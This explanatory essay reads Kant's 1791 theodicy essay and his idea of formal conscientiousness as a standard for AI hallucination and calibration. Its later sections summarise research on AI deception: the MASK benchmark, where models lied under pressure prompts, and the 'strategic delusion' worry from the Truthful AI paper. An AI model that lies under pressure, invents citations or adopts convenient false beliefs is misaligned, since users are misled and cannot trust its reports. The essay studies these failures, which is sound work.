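# Kant's Formal Conscientiousness as a Standard for AI Calibration and Hallucination

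## Kant's essay of 1791 and the question it raises for AI

In *On the miscarriage of all philosophical trials in theodicy* (1791), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant described a duty he called *formal conscientiousness*. It applies to anyone who tells others, or themselves, what they believe. They must take care to become aware of what they hold to be true, and must not profess a conviction they are not aware of having. Kant wrote that people cannot always guarantee that what they say is true, since they can be mistaken, but they can and must guarantee that they say it truthfully.

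The duty bears on a problem with chatbots. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods fluently and in a confident tone, and it is not obvious what honesty would require of them instead. They might owe their users only an accurate account of how sure they are, or they might owe them confidence that the evidence justifies. Kant was writing about confessions of faith, and the duty is hard to understand without some knowledge of what he was arguing against and who was in power at the time.

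### The trial of the theodicies

A theodicy is a defence of God's wisdom and goodness against the objection that the world contains so much evil. Klein (2015), in *Sobre o fracasso de toda tentativa filosófica na teodiceia*, traces the word to Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who coined it in 1710 in reply to Pierre Bayle's view that reason cannot explain how evil is possible. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed tens of thousands of people, revived the dispute, and Voltaire used it to attack Leibniz's optimism.

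Kant presents theodicy as a lawsuit. Human reason brings the complaint, citing whatever in the world seems contrary to any good purpose, and whoever offers a theodicy acts as defence counsel. Counsel must answer the complaint on its merits and may not seek dismissal on the ground that a human court has no jurisdiction over God. The three charges are against God's holiness as lawgiver, his goodness as ruler and his justice as judge. Kant considers three replies to each charge. He refutes all nine defences, as Shell (2026) counts them in *Kant's Political Theodicy*.

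One reply to the charge that the wicked go unpunished is that their own conscience torments them. Kant answers that people who argue this way assume the villain has an honest person's conscience. A scoundrel without conscientiousness feels no such torment, and if he escapes outward punishment, he simply laughs at people who fret over their faults. Another defence holds that this life is a hard period of testing before a happy one. Kant objects that one can assert this but cannot see that it is true.

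The trial ends with neither a conviction nor a proper acquittal, because no theodicy has delivered what it promised and the doubts about God's wisdom do not disprove it. Kant thinks the case would close for good if we attained a "negative wisdom," an insight into how little human reason may presume to know about things too high for it. He then turns to the Bible for an example of someone who arrives at that insight honestly.

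### Job and his friends

The Book of Job is about a good man who, in Kant's description, has health, wealth, freedom, authority over people he can make happy, a loving family, friends and a clear conscience. A sudden misfortune takes all of it except the conscience. Friends arrive, supposedly to comfort him, and argue with him about why this has happened. They hold that all suffering is God's punishment for wrongdoing. They cannot name any crime of Job's, but they conclude that he must have committed one, because otherwise God would be unjust. Job insists that he has nothing to reproach himself with beyond ordinary human frailty, and says that God does as he wills.

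Kant finds little of interest in either side's reasoning and attends instead to its manner. In the German text of Kant's *Anthropologisch-praktische Schriften*, an 1838 edition of his shorter works, Job speaks as he thinks and as he feels (*wie ihm zu Muthe ist*), and as anyone in his position would probably feel. *Theodicy and Honesty* (Wood, 2026) quotes an English version in which Job speaks with "courage", and Klein's Portuguese version uses the equivalent word. But the German idiom refers to a state of mind, not bravery. Kant admires the match between what Job says and what he thinks and feels.

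Job's friends talk as if the powerful being whose case they are judging were secretly listening, and they care more about his favour than about the truth. Kant accuses them of making a show of asserting things they would have had to admit they did not understand, and of feigning a conviction they did not have.

God finally shows Job the beautiful and terrible sides of creation, including creatures well fitted to their own ends that bring ruin on others. Job admits that he spoke unwisely about matters beyond him, though not wickedly, since he knows he was honest. God condemns the friends. Kant remarks that the friends might have looked better on theory alone, because they made a greater show of speculative reason and pious humility. Job won because he admitted his doubts openly and would not fake a conviction, not because he had superior insight. Shell goes a little further and reads both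 Job and his friends as mistaken in their theology. If that is right, God prefers Job for his sincerity even though Job was also wrong.

### The edict of 1788

Prussian clergymen in 1791 had reason to recognise the friends' situation. Under Frederick the Great, who reigned from 1740 to 1786, many kinds of theology had flourished in the universities and the Lutheran church. His successor, Frederick William II, put Johann Christoph Wöllner, an opponent of the Enlightenment, in charge of religious affairs. Wöllner's *Edict on Religion* of 9 July 1788 forbade the clergy to depart from official doctrine, though it also extended toleration to Jews and to pacifist Protestant sects. According to Klein, a separate censorship edict followed on 18 December, but Wood treats the two edicts as one.

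According to the encyclopedia entry *Woellner, Johann Christoph*, the edict said the state would not bind the consciences of clergy and teachers, but they had to stop teaching anything contrary to religion, on pain of dismissal and possibly further punishment. Shell describes a stricter demand for adherence to the church's official tenets in all religious utterances, private as well as public. In practice, officials came to want belief as well as compliant speech. Enforcement tightened from 1790, and Klein reports a law of that year requiring candidates in theology to swear an oath that they adhered to Christianity, not merely that they knew its doctrines.

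Wood writes that officials checked doubtful clergymen by making them preach on texts likely to expose them, such as miracle stories, while state informants attended the sermons and reported back. J. G. Hasse, a colleague of Kant's at Königsberg who applied historical methods to the Bible, had to choose between recanting his teachings and losing his professorship. He recanted, which destroyed his academic reputation.

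Wood argues that these forced professions of faith are the essay's real subject and that theodicy is a pretext. He notes that Kant dismisses the philosophical defences so quickly and contemptuously that they can hardly be the point, and devotes his last pages to sincerity. He also cites the parallel between Job's friends, who flatter a God they imagine is eavesdropping, and the preachers, who had an actual informant in the congregation. On Wood's account of Kant, an authority that makes people profess what they do not believe forces them to lie, and in time they may no longer be able to tell what they do believe.

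Wood takes up an apparent difficulty. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant had allowed the state to regulate what clergymen say in their official capacity, so he might seem to have no ground for objecting to oaths of faith. But a clergyman speaking in that capacity could say "our church teaches this, and here are its arguments" without claiming to be convinced himself. He tells no lie as long as he does not pretend to be doing anything else. An oath of faith removes that option because it concerns what he himself believes.

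It is harder to say how much of the essay the edict explains, because Kant never said why he wrote it, as the translator's introduction to the 1996 Cambridge edition points out. The introduction does link one aside to Wöllner's policies. Kant says that Job would have fared badly before any church tribunal of the day, "one alone excepted", and the exception is evidently the Berlin High Consistory, whose enlightened members were obstructing Wöllner. Muchnik (2026), in *Judging The Inner Judge*, looks for the motive in Kant's own past. Kant had defended God's wisdom in his lectures of 1783–84, after arguing in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that humans cannot have such knowledge, and Muchnik thinks the 1791 essay puts Kant's earlier self on trial.

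Kant's concern also predates the edict, which counts against treating the edict as the full explanation. In a 1775 letter that Wood quotes, written thirteen years before the edict, Kant told the writer J. C. Lavater that, like Job, he thought it a sin to flatter God with inner confessions that fear had perhaps forced out. The edict probably explains why Kant published on the concern when he did, and why he portrays Job's friends so harshly. But the duty applies beyond Wöllner's Prussia, since Kant states it for whatever a person says to themselves or to anyone else.

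### Assent, confidence and an invented citation

Kant calls what the friends misreport *Fürwahrhalten*, literally "holding to be true", which English translators often render as *assent*. Assent comes in kinds and degrees, so a person can misreport how firmly they hold something to be true as well as whether they do.

A student asks a chatbot for a journal article on night shifts and memory in nurses. The chatbot supplies one, with two authors, a plausible title, the name of a real journal, a volume number and a page range, but the student looks it up and finds that no such article exists. This is *confident confabulation*, a fluent, made-up answer stated as fact, and it is the kind of AI "hallucination" at issue here.

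The chatbot could have hedged or abstained instead. *Hedging* is presenting a claim as less than certain, for example "there may be a paper on this in one of the nursing journals, but check before you cite it". *Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

The honest answer depends on how sure the chatbot was, and "how sure" can mean two things. *Held confidence* is how strongly a speaker takes a claim to be true or, in a model, the nearest internal equivalent, assuming for now that one exists. *Stated confidence* is how sure the speaker's words make them sound. *Faithful expression* means that the two match.

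*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and how often the claims made with it are true. If a chatbot gives a hundred citations with 90 per cent confidence and is well calibrated, about ninety of them exist. One bad citation therefore proves nothing about calibration, because a well-calibrated speaker who is 90 per cent sure will still be wrong one time in ten. One can also measure held and stated confidence separately, and they can come out differently. Suppose that four chatbots each supply a hundred citations, and that for each of them sixty of the hundred exist:

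| Chatbot | Held confidence | Stated confidence | Faithful expression? | Which confidence is calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | Yes | Neither |
| B | 60% | 90% | No | Held only |
| C | 90% | 60% | No | Stated only |
| D | 60% | 60% | Yes | Both |

A developer could produce Chatbot C, odd as it looks, by adjusting the system's wording to fit its track record without changing its held confidence. Users would get reliable warnings, but the system would, in Kant's terms, be professing something other than its assent.

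### What the duty might require

Kant's duty clearly concerns faithful expression. Chatbot B overstates its confidence, and if it has anything like an assent that it could misreport, it is doing what Job's friends did. It is much less clear whether the duty also concerns calibration, and there are two possible answers.

One answer is that the duty requires only that speakers report their assent. They must examine what they hold to be true and how firmly they hold it, and then say so. They may state a firm conviction firmly, and if it turns out to be false, they have made a mistake but haven't breached the duty. They have to hedge or abstain only where their own confidence is low. Job's acquittal fits this answer well, since he had no better insight than his friends. Wood's political reading fits it too, because a compelled oath is wrong in separating a person's words from their conviction,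 whether or not the conviction has good grounds.

The other answer is that the duty also governs how speakers form their beliefs. On this view, someone who never examined the grounds for a belief, or who let fear or convenience settle it, would fall short even if they reported the belief exactly. The story of Job also supports this answer, because Kant reproaches Job's friends for asserting what they had no insight into as well as for feigning. A friend who had talked himself into believing in Job's guilt would no longer be feigning, but he would understand God's ways no better than before, and it is not obvious that Kant would excuse him. Kant seems less likely to do so on Muchnik's reading, in which the essay's target is reason that fails to recognise its own limits.

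Chatbot A is as sure as it sounds and wrong four times in ten, and whether it has done its duty depends on which of the two answers is right. If the duty is only to report one's assent, A has met it, and the invented article is a defect of knowledge that engineers have other reasons to fix. If the duty also covers how one came to assent, A's confidence is itself a failing, and either the chatbot or the people who trained it had a duty to the student to take more care before it named any article.

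## Untruth and untruthfulness

Kant separates being wrong from being untruthful at the start of the essay's closing remark (8:267 in the standard German edition). He requires people to be truthful but not to be right, because a speaker "has immediate consciousness" of whether a declaration is truthful, in the English wording of Chignell's *Belief, Sincerity, and Certainty in Kant's "Theodicy" Essay* (2026).

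An *untruth* is a mismatch between what someone says and how things are, while *untruthfulness* is a mismatch between what they say and what they are aware of holding true.

### Two comparisons

To find out whether a statement is true, a speaker compares it with its object, the thing it is about. Kant assigns this comparison to the understanding, the faculty people use to make judgements about things. A farmer who says that the footbridge downstream is open is making a claim about the bridge, and he can get it wrong through old information or bad reasoning, however much he wants to be right.

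An avowal of assent requires a different comparison. When the farmer says he believes the bridge is open, he has to compare what he says with the subject, that is, with himself, and Kant says that he does so before his conscience. In Kant's writings of the 1790s, conscience is the capacity by which a person judges their own judging, not a set of moral rules or a feeling of guilt. The farmer asks himself whether he really takes the bridge to be open, and he can answer without going to look at it.

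An ordinary assertion involves both comparisons, because someone who says "the bridge is open" also presents himself as believing it. Kant therefore holds that people lie if they make a declaration about the object without being conscious of assenting to it, since they are then pretending to something other than what they are conscious of. This definition covers a speaker who believes the opposite of what he says, and apparently also one who has never checked what he believes.

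Klein applies "true" and "false" to a judgement, whoever makes it, and "truthful" and "lying" to the attitude a person takes in uttering it. He concludes that someone can unknowingly say something false, but nobody can unknowingly lie.

Kant's later definitions of lying take the same view. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), a liar is someone who does not believe what he tells another. Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, argues that Kant's liar misreports his own thoughts, whether or not he misleads anyone about the world. Most philosophers assume instead that Kant followed the traditional definition of lying, which requires an intention to deceive. Bacin's example comes from Kant's lectures of the 1770s. A thief who already knows that I have money asks me whether I have any on me. If I say no, I cannot deceive him, but Kant still treats the answer as a potential lie because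 it declares what is in my mind. In those lectures he was willing to excuse the answer because the thief had extorted it, but he later withdrew the excuse. Kant defines a lie as an intentional *Unwahrheit*, literally "untruth", in the expression of one's thoughts, but he means untruthfulness.

### Four cases

The two comparisons can give different results, so there are four possible cases. A walker asks the farmer whether the footbridge is open. The farmer crossed it yesterday and believes it is. He may say so, or he may say it is closed, because he wants the walker to have lunch at his sister's inn instead. A flood may or may not have carried the bridge away overnight.

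| What the farmer says | The bridge | True? | Truthful? | Does Kant blame him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's open" | Still there | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It's open" | Gone | No | Yes | No |
| "It's closed" | Gone | Yes | No | Yes |
| "It's closed" | Still there | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the flood has taken out the bridge and the farmer does not know it. If he honestly says "open," the walker makes a wasted trip to the river. If he lies and says "closed," his statement happens to be true and saves the walker the trip. Kant blames the farmer only for the lie, despite its better result, because only in lying does he present as his belief something he does not believe.

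Job and his friends fit the same table. If Shell is right that Job's theology was mistaken, Job belongs in the second row. If Job had secretly committed some crime, his friends would have been right about him, but they would have been feigning their conviction all the same, so Kant's complaint against them would still apply.

For Kant, a lie need not hurt anyone to be wrong. Near the end of the 1791 essay, he says that hostility can be permissible and even good in some circumstances, for instance against people who incorrigibly disturb the peace, but that a lie is bad whatever purpose it serves. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to his book on Kant's later essay about lying, quotes a related argument from the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Someone who tries to prove the duty of truthfulness from the harm that lies do has proved a duty of benevolence instead. If so, a lie that happens to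 help the walker still violates the duty of truthfulness, though it may not violate the duty of benevolence.

### What "ought implies can" excuses

Kant leaves truth out of the duty because a person can be bound only to what they can vouch for, an application of the principle that "ought implies can". The farmer cannot control floods or see every bridge from where he stands, but he can report his own belief, at least if Kant is right that people are immediately conscious of what they hold true.

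It is easy to take more from this principle than it supports. Kant's argument seems to run as follows:

1. Nobody can guarantee that everything they say is true.
2. Nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.
3. So nobody has a duty to guarantee that everything they say is true.

The conclusion follows, but "ought implies can" excuses only the false statements that a speaker could not have avoided. A driver cannot guarantee that she will never hit anyone, but that does not excuse her if she hits someone while reading a message on her phone, because she could have been watching the road. Suppose that the farmer's kitchen window looks out on the bridge. He could not have guaranteed the truth of everything he said that morning, but he could have avoided this particular untruth by looking out of the window.

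It seems sensible to call a mistake avoidable only if the speaker could have found it with as much care as the occasion called for. If the bridge fell five minutes ago and out of sight, the farmer could not have found his. One could object that speakers can always avoid a false statement by keeping quiet, but then the principle would excuse nothing, not even the mistake of a farmer with no window, and people who held themselves to that standard could hardly tell each other anything. Instead of keeping quiet, the farmer could also have said "it was open yesterday", which would have been true whatever the flood did.

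Kant probably would not have objected to any of this. In the handbook on logic that a former student compiled from his notes, he attributes ignorance to the limits of the understanding but says that we have only ourselves to blame for error. So he cannot have thought that every honest mistake is blameless. Chignell reaches a similar view about religious belief. He describes a person who sincerely holds a belief and can state the grounds for it, but whose grounds are not good enough. Chignell thinks this is presumably closer to negligence than to sin, though the negligence may sometimes be culpable. He suspects that some of Job's friends were in this position and were not simply faking.

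The farmer who did not look out of the window is therefore truthful but careless. His carelessness may breach the duty Kant states at 8:267 or a different one. Kant's sentence there demands only truthfulness, and he has a separate term, *material conscientiousness*, for caution about being wrong.

Kant still treats truthfulness as the duty in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), his reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant. Constant thought that a murderer looking for his victim has no right to the truth. Kant answers that "a right to the truth" makes no sense, because it would let someone's will decide whether a statement is true, and that people have a right only to their own truthfulness. He imagines a householder who honestly says that the victim is at home, but the victim has slipped out and the murderer misses him. In a second case, the householder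 says that the victim is out, believing this to be a lie, but the victim has left and the murderer meets him on the way. Kant would hold the second householder answerable for the death, even though what he said was true. As Timmermann points out, Kant does not require anyone to volunteer the victim's whereabouts. The householder must be truthful if he has to speak, and Kant stipulates that he cannot avoid answering yes or no.

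### The case for judging machines by truth

AI researchers have had to choose between the same two comparisons. An early and detailed treatment is by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who proposed standards for AI systems that make statements in ordinary language. They were writing about systems like GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI that came out two years before ChatGPT. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement *S*:

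- **Truthful:** if the system states *S*, then *S* is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states *S*, then it believes *S*.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes *S*, then *S* is true.

Their vocabulary differs from Kant's, which can cause confusion. Their "truthfulness" is Kant's truth, and their "honesty" is Kant's truthfulness. A system that is both honest and undeluded must also be truthful in their sense, since it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. An honest system can still say something false if it is mistaken, like the farmer who has not heard about the flood.

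Evans and colleagues recommended that society hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, by which they meant saying what is true about the world. Their main reason was that nobody could easily establish what a machine believes, or whether the systems of the time had beliefs at all. An inspector can check whether a statement about a bridge is true by looking at the bridge, but to check whether it is honest, the inspector would have to find the belief behind it. A developer who wanted to escape that check could build a system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. Training could also make a system's beliefs opaque without anyone intending it, if the system earned more reward when it was free to lie.

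They also doubt that every AI system will have a single speaker whose beliefs one can check. They compare such a system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely tells the public something that other employees know to be false. The company has arguably lied, though the spokesperson has not. A large network of AI systems could likewise produce falsehoods without any part contradicting its own beliefs. A standard of truth would still apply, because one could hold the company that built the network responsible for its output.

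They also worried about what they call *strategic delusion*. Suppose that training rewards a system for being honest and also for making some false but profitable claim. The system can do both by coming to believe the claim. A developer might even cause this deliberately and switch the false belief on only when it was useful. Kant faces the same problem if his duty requires only sincerity, because the farmer could escape blame by first talking himself into believing that the bridge was closed.

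Kant's remark that nobody can always guarantee the truth seems to be an objection to the whole proposal, a difficulty Evans and colleagues had seen. They thought it unfair to penalise a system for a false statement if all the information suggested it was true, so their standard forbids only "negligent falsehoods", roughly those that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. This applies the narrower reading of "ought implies can" to machines. They also noticed that a system that had no beliefs and said nothing would meet all three definitions, and concluded that developers must also aim for useful answers.

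The disagreement with Kant is smaller than it first appears, because the two proposals have different purposes. Evans and colleagues wanted a rule that outsiders could enforce, while Kant was describing what people can demand of themselves before their own conscience, which a regulator cannot inspect and nobody else needs to verify. Evans and colleagues also thought that certifying some systems as honest could be a useful part of a wider standard. Their best guess was only that enforcing honesty by itself would not be enough.

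### Scoring honesty and accuracy separately

Four years later, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty, which Evans and colleagues had thought very hard to establish. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models, and MASK stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge". Ren and colleagues complained that many tests of honesty really measure how much a model knows. They cite the AI company Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models give accurate and factual information. On such a test, a model can look more honest just because it has learned more facts.

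MASK keeps 500 of its 1,500 examples private to detect models overfitted to the public ones. Each example starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). MASK then prompts the model in two ways. A *pressure prompt* gives it a reason to say something false in a setting where the output could plausibly mislead someone, such as a press statement or a grant proposal. *Belief elicitation prompts* ask about the same proposition neutrally. MASK asks the neutral question three times, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, to check whether the model's answers are consistent.

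If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. This is a working definition, and they acknowledge the dispute over whether models believe anything in the human sense. They avoid pressure prompts that claim new evidence, because these might change the model's belief. The test works only if the belief stays fixed while the pressure changes, much as the farmer's belief does in all four rows of the table.

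A second language model then reads the answers and extracts what each one says about the proposition, and a program makes two comparisons. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the researchers count a lie. If the belief contradicts the known answer, they count an inaccuracy. The terms line up as follows:

| What is compared | Kant at 8:267 | Evans and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
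|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and world | Truth | Truthfulness | No separate score |
| Statement and belief | Truthfulness | Honesty | Honesty |
| Belief and world | No separate term | Being undeluded | Accuracy |

The two scores can reproduce all four of the farmer's cases. If a model has the wrong belief about a yes-or-no question and contradicts that belief under pressure, it states the truth. MASK counts this as a lie, as Kant would, but a test of only the statement's accuracy would give the model full marks.

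Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models and found that most lied often under pressure. Among the ten whose rates they list, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and xAI's Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, so a model can raise it by dodging the question. No model the researchers report was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced these, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates should not be taken to describe current systems.

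The researchers then compared the scores of 27 models from five families with the amount of computation used to train them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (+0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that the two comparisons measure different things in machines as well as in people.

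The negative figure is weaker evidence that scale makes models dishonest. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores largely to design decisions and later training. The scoring may also contribute to the negative figure. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record "no belief" and do not count a lie. Larger models answer consistently more often, so they have more opportunities to be recorded as contradicting themselves. A small model may score well partly because it has no settled view to contradict.

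Two checks suggest that the test detects something like lying. When the researchers asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, its report of whether it had lied matched their label in 83.6 per cent of the clear cases. When they told two versions of Meta's older Llama 2 model to be honest and truthful, the honesty scores rose by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent. The instruction gave the models no new facts, so ignorance cannot explain all of their earlier false statements. The measurements are fairly rough, though. The automated scoring agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86.4 per cent of a 150-example sample, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

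If the chatbot that invented a journal article were asked the same question three times and named a different article each time, a test built like MASK would place it in the "no belief" category and find no lie, because there would be no belief to contradict. Kant's definition is wider because it also covers someone who declares something true without being conscious of holding it true.

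## Formal and material conscientiousness

Kant calls the truthfulness he demands *formal conscientiousness* and contrasts it with *material conscientiousness*, which is a kind of caution. He describes the formal kind twice, about a dozen lines apart. A person can satisfy one description and fail the other, so it matters which one states the duty.

### Caution about doing wrong

Kant describes material conscientiousness as the "caution of not venturing anything on the danger that it might be wrong" (8:268, English translation as quoted in Di Giulio 2024, *Between Faith and Judgement*). The German word for "wrong" here is *unrecht*, which normally means morally wrong rather than factually incorrect. Kant repeats the formula almost word for word in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) and adds a Latin version from Pliny, *quod dubitas, ne feceris* ("do not do what you are in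 doubt about"). The caution therefore concerns actions, and a factual mistake is relevant to it only if acting on the mistake might wrong someone.

Suppose a diner with a severe nut allergy asks a cook whether the soup contains nuts. A false answer could kill him, so a materially conscientious cook reads the label on the stock before answering. She would need to take much less care if he asked how old the recipe was.

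Kant sets a strict standard for this caution. In the *Religion* he says that a person must be certain that an action is not wrong, and may not act on the mere opinion that it is all right. As Di Giulio explains, he was attacking *probabilism*, a doctrine of Catholic moral theology that held such an opinion to be enough. "Probable" here meant deserving of approval, rather than statistically likely. An opinion could be probable because many people or respected theologians held it. Someone who wanted to do something dubious could therefore look for an authority who allowed it. In his lectures of the 1770s Kant was already calling probabilism a way people persuade themselves that they have acted on principle.

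Kant objects to people acting on opinions that they have borrowed or only half examined. He is not asking for some very high probability, such as 99 per cent. On Di Giulio's account, people reach the certainty he requires by knowing that they have judged the case carefully and honestly, though they may still have judged it wrongly.

### Two descriptions of formal conscientiousness

Kant first describes formal conscientiousness as the consciousness (*Bewußtsein*) of having applied this caution in the given case. Klein's Portuguese translation leaves out "consciousness" and mentions only the use of caution, which makes formal conscientiousness hard to tell apart from the material kind. Di Giulio's paraphrase keeps "consciousness" but describes the caution as "utmost", a word Kant does not use.

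After a short argument that conscience cannot err, Kant describes formal conscientiousness again, this time as the care (*Sorgfalt*) to become aware of one's belief, or lack of belief, and to profess no assent of which one is not aware. He uses the same German term in both places, but Klein translates it into Portuguese first as formal "integrity" and then as formal "consciousness" or "conscience", so a Portuguese reader might not realise that Kant is describing one thing twice. Shell's English translation tells people to avoid "pretending to hold for true what we do not", whereas Kant forbids them to profess an assent they are not *aware* of. Someone who professed a belief they did hold, but had never checked whether they held it, would comply with Shell's wording but not with Kant's.

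Being aware of having applied caution demands more than taking care about one's assent. A person can be aware of having applied caution only if they did apply it, just as they can be aware of having read a label only if they did read it. Taking care about one's assent requires only introspection.

Suppose three cooks answer the diner. Anna reads the label, sees no nuts on it and tells him so. Ben doesn't read it, but he asks himself whether he really believes the soup is free of nuts, finds that he is quite sure, and says "no nuts". Clara says "no nuts" without reading the label or asking herself anything. Anna satisfies both of Kant's descriptions and Clara satisfies neither. Ben has taken care about his assent but not about the soup, so he cannot be aware of having been cautious about the soup.

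Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, find a similar split across Kant's late writings. Kant sometimes says that people use conscience to judge whether they have made a moral judgement at all, and sometimes whether they have examined the case diligently. They point out that people can do either without the other. Ben, for example, has a belief but has examined nothing, while Anna might examine the label, find half of it illegible, and end up with no belief either way.

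For moral judgements, they argue, Kant treats the two questions as equivalent, because he requires a special certainty of such judgements. A person who has not examined an action with due care cannot yet make a genuine moral judgement about it. This argument does not cover the soup case, because Ben's belief about the nuts is a real belief, however he came by it. Kant's two descriptions are therefore still not equivalent for ordinary matters of fact.

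One can try to reconcile them in two ways. Di Giulio makes the caution part of the formal duty. On her reading, people are entitled to say they believe they are right because they are conscious of having judged carefully. Ben would fail that test. "This caution" can also be read as applying to the profession of belief itself. A person who says "I believe" is making a statement about themselves, and the danger is that it will be a lie. On this reading Ben passes, because the only caution required is to look inward before speaking.

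The 1791 text seems to favour the weaker reading. Kant introduces formal conscientiousness as another name for truthfulness, and says that the judgement of conscience "merely says that I judge the object in such-and-such a way", which leaves open how well I judged it. The *Religion* supports Di Giulio's reading, since Kant writes there that reason judges whether it has examined actions "with all diligence". She herself notes that caution is more prominent in the *Religion* and truthfulness in the essay on theodicy. Kant may have found it easier to move between truthfulness and caution because the German *gewissenhaft*, like the English "conscientious", describes both someone who follows their conscience and someone who works with care. Knappik and Mayr trace this double meaning back to the seventeenth century.

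If the weaker reading is right, Ben has not breached formal conscientiousness, but he has still breached material conscientiousness because he risked poisoning the diner.

### Striving to be honest

Shell argues that in the 1791 essay Kant replaced sincerity with conscientiousness as the highest moral goal. She defines sincerity as honesty before the bar of conscience and conscientiousness as *striving* to be honest. Her main evidence is Kant's remark that people know how to falsify what they declare even to their own conscience (8:270). If they are that prone to deceiving themselves, complete sincerity is an ideal. On her reading, Job represents that ideal and other people can only approach it. They are accountable only for trying as hard as they can to be honest with themselves, so far as they are aware.

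Shell connects this with a change in Kant's audience. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he had left it mainly to philosophers to distinguish real conviction from *persuasion*, which is assent on subjective grounds that a person mistakes for objective ones. He hoped that enlightened views of religion would spread from scholars and clergy to everyone else, but stricter enforcement of Wöllner's edict stopped them from spreading this way. On her account, in 1791 Kant asked the public to be honest with themselves about what they believed, which they could do without philosophical training.

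Shell's word "replacement" is probably too strong. In the same closing remark, Kant calls sincerity the chief requirement in matters of faith and says that people can and must guarantee their truthfulness, which is more than trying to be truthful. But his second description of formal conscientiousness is about care, which is a kind of effort. The passages are consistent if sincerity is still the standard and conscientiousness is the effort people owe in trying to meet it. On that reading, someone who examined herself as carefully as she could and still misjudged what she believed would have done her duty, if such a mistake is possible at all.

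Wood also worries that people can put themselves beyond criticism, whatever they do, by making themselves the sole and infallible judges of what they sincerely think. Ben could answer any complaint about the soup by saying he had sincerely believed it was safe. Wood mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's view that the demand for sincerity can be a form of bad faith. It requires people to be exactly what their past actions have made of them, which helps them ignore their freedom to act differently.

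Wood thinks that Kant avoids the trouble by treating sincerity as a relation between what people declare and what they are immediately aware of before their own conscience, rather than between what they say and what they *are*. On this view, a person's conscience is the final authority on whether they are being truthful, but not on whether what they say is true. Ben's sincerity would show that he had not lied, but anyone could still tell him that there were nuts in the soup. A person can also be sincere without being certain. Wood points out that Kant accepts a "doubting faith" (*Zweifelglaube*), provided that the believer admits the doubt.

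This is a good answer to people who offer their sincerity as support for a claim, because sincerely believing a claim is no evidence that it is true. It is less useful against careless believers, because it lets a critic say that Ben was mistaken but not that he should have been less sure. To say he should have been less sure, the critic has to appeal to material conscientiousness or to Di Giulio's stronger reading of formal conscientiousness.

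### Saying "I believe" without looking

Kant illustrates the duty with a person who says to himself, or to God in a confession of faith, that he believes something, without looking into himself to see whether he is aware of believing it, or of believing it that strongly. Kant calls this person a liar. He considers the lie the most absurd possible, because God can see into the heart, and the most wicked, because it undermines sincerity, the basis of every virtuous intention. He expects that where professing a belief is profitable, people will profess it outwardly and inwardly without looking, and that the falsehood will in time enter the whole community's way of thinking.

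"Liar" seems a harsh word for the person in Kant's example, since he may not have said anything he thinks is false. He may even have the belief, and would have found it if he had looked. Di Giulio describes two ways of feigning assent. Speakers can claim more certainty than they have, or present a judgement that differs from the one they hold. In both cases they misreport a judgement they have, whereas the person in Kant's example has not found out what his judgement is.

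A man who confesses a faith without checking whether he believes it misrepresents his awareness, because "I believe" in a confession of faith implies that the speaker has looked for the belief in himself and found it. On this reading, the example is compatible with Klein's principle that nobody can lie without knowing it. The man may not know whether he believes, but he can presumably tell that he has not checked.

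In 1797 Kant defines a lie more narrowly, as an *intentional* untruth in the expression of one's thoughts. He treats such a lie as a breach of a duty to oneself, and his example of an inner lie closely resembles the one from 1791. A man finds that he does not believe in a future judge of the world, but he professes the belief in his thoughts because he reckons that doing so can do no harm and might win him some favour. Neither example requires a plan to deceive another person, but only the 1797 liar knows that what he says about himself is untrue, since the man in the 1791 essay has not checked whether he believes what he professes.

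One could fit the earlier example into the later definition by saying that the man intends to pass himself off as having looked. That is plausible for some of the people Kant had in mind. Wood describes believers who recite a creed and deliberately avoid asking what it means or whether they have grounds for it, for fear of discovering that they cannot honestly accept it. It is less plausible for Clara, who said "no nuts" out of habit and never considered whether she had looked into herself. She was careless, and seriously so with an allergic diner, but calling her answer an intentional untruth is a stretch.

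Kant's 1791 wording makes no exception for people like Clara. But he was writing about confessions of faith. The whole purpose of such a confession is to state what one believes, so failing to check whether one believes it is harder to excuse.

### Lying to God

It may seem odd that anyone could lie to God. The traditional definition of a lie, which First Things' *Truth–or Consequences* traces to Augustine, requires an intention to deceive. Nobody who remembers that God is omniscient could reasonably hope to deceive him.

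Sorensen and Proops (2024), in *How to lie to God*, argue that Kant accepted Augustine's requirement for most of his career but eventually gave it up, following Thomas Aquinas in adopting a teleological conception of lying that goes back to Aristotle. A teleological conception defines a thing by its purpose. On this view, the purpose of assertion is to communicate what the speaker thinks, and someone who uses it to communicate the opposite is lying, even if no listener could be fooled. Sorensen and Proops think this change was an improvement because they hold that it is possible to lie to an omniscient being.

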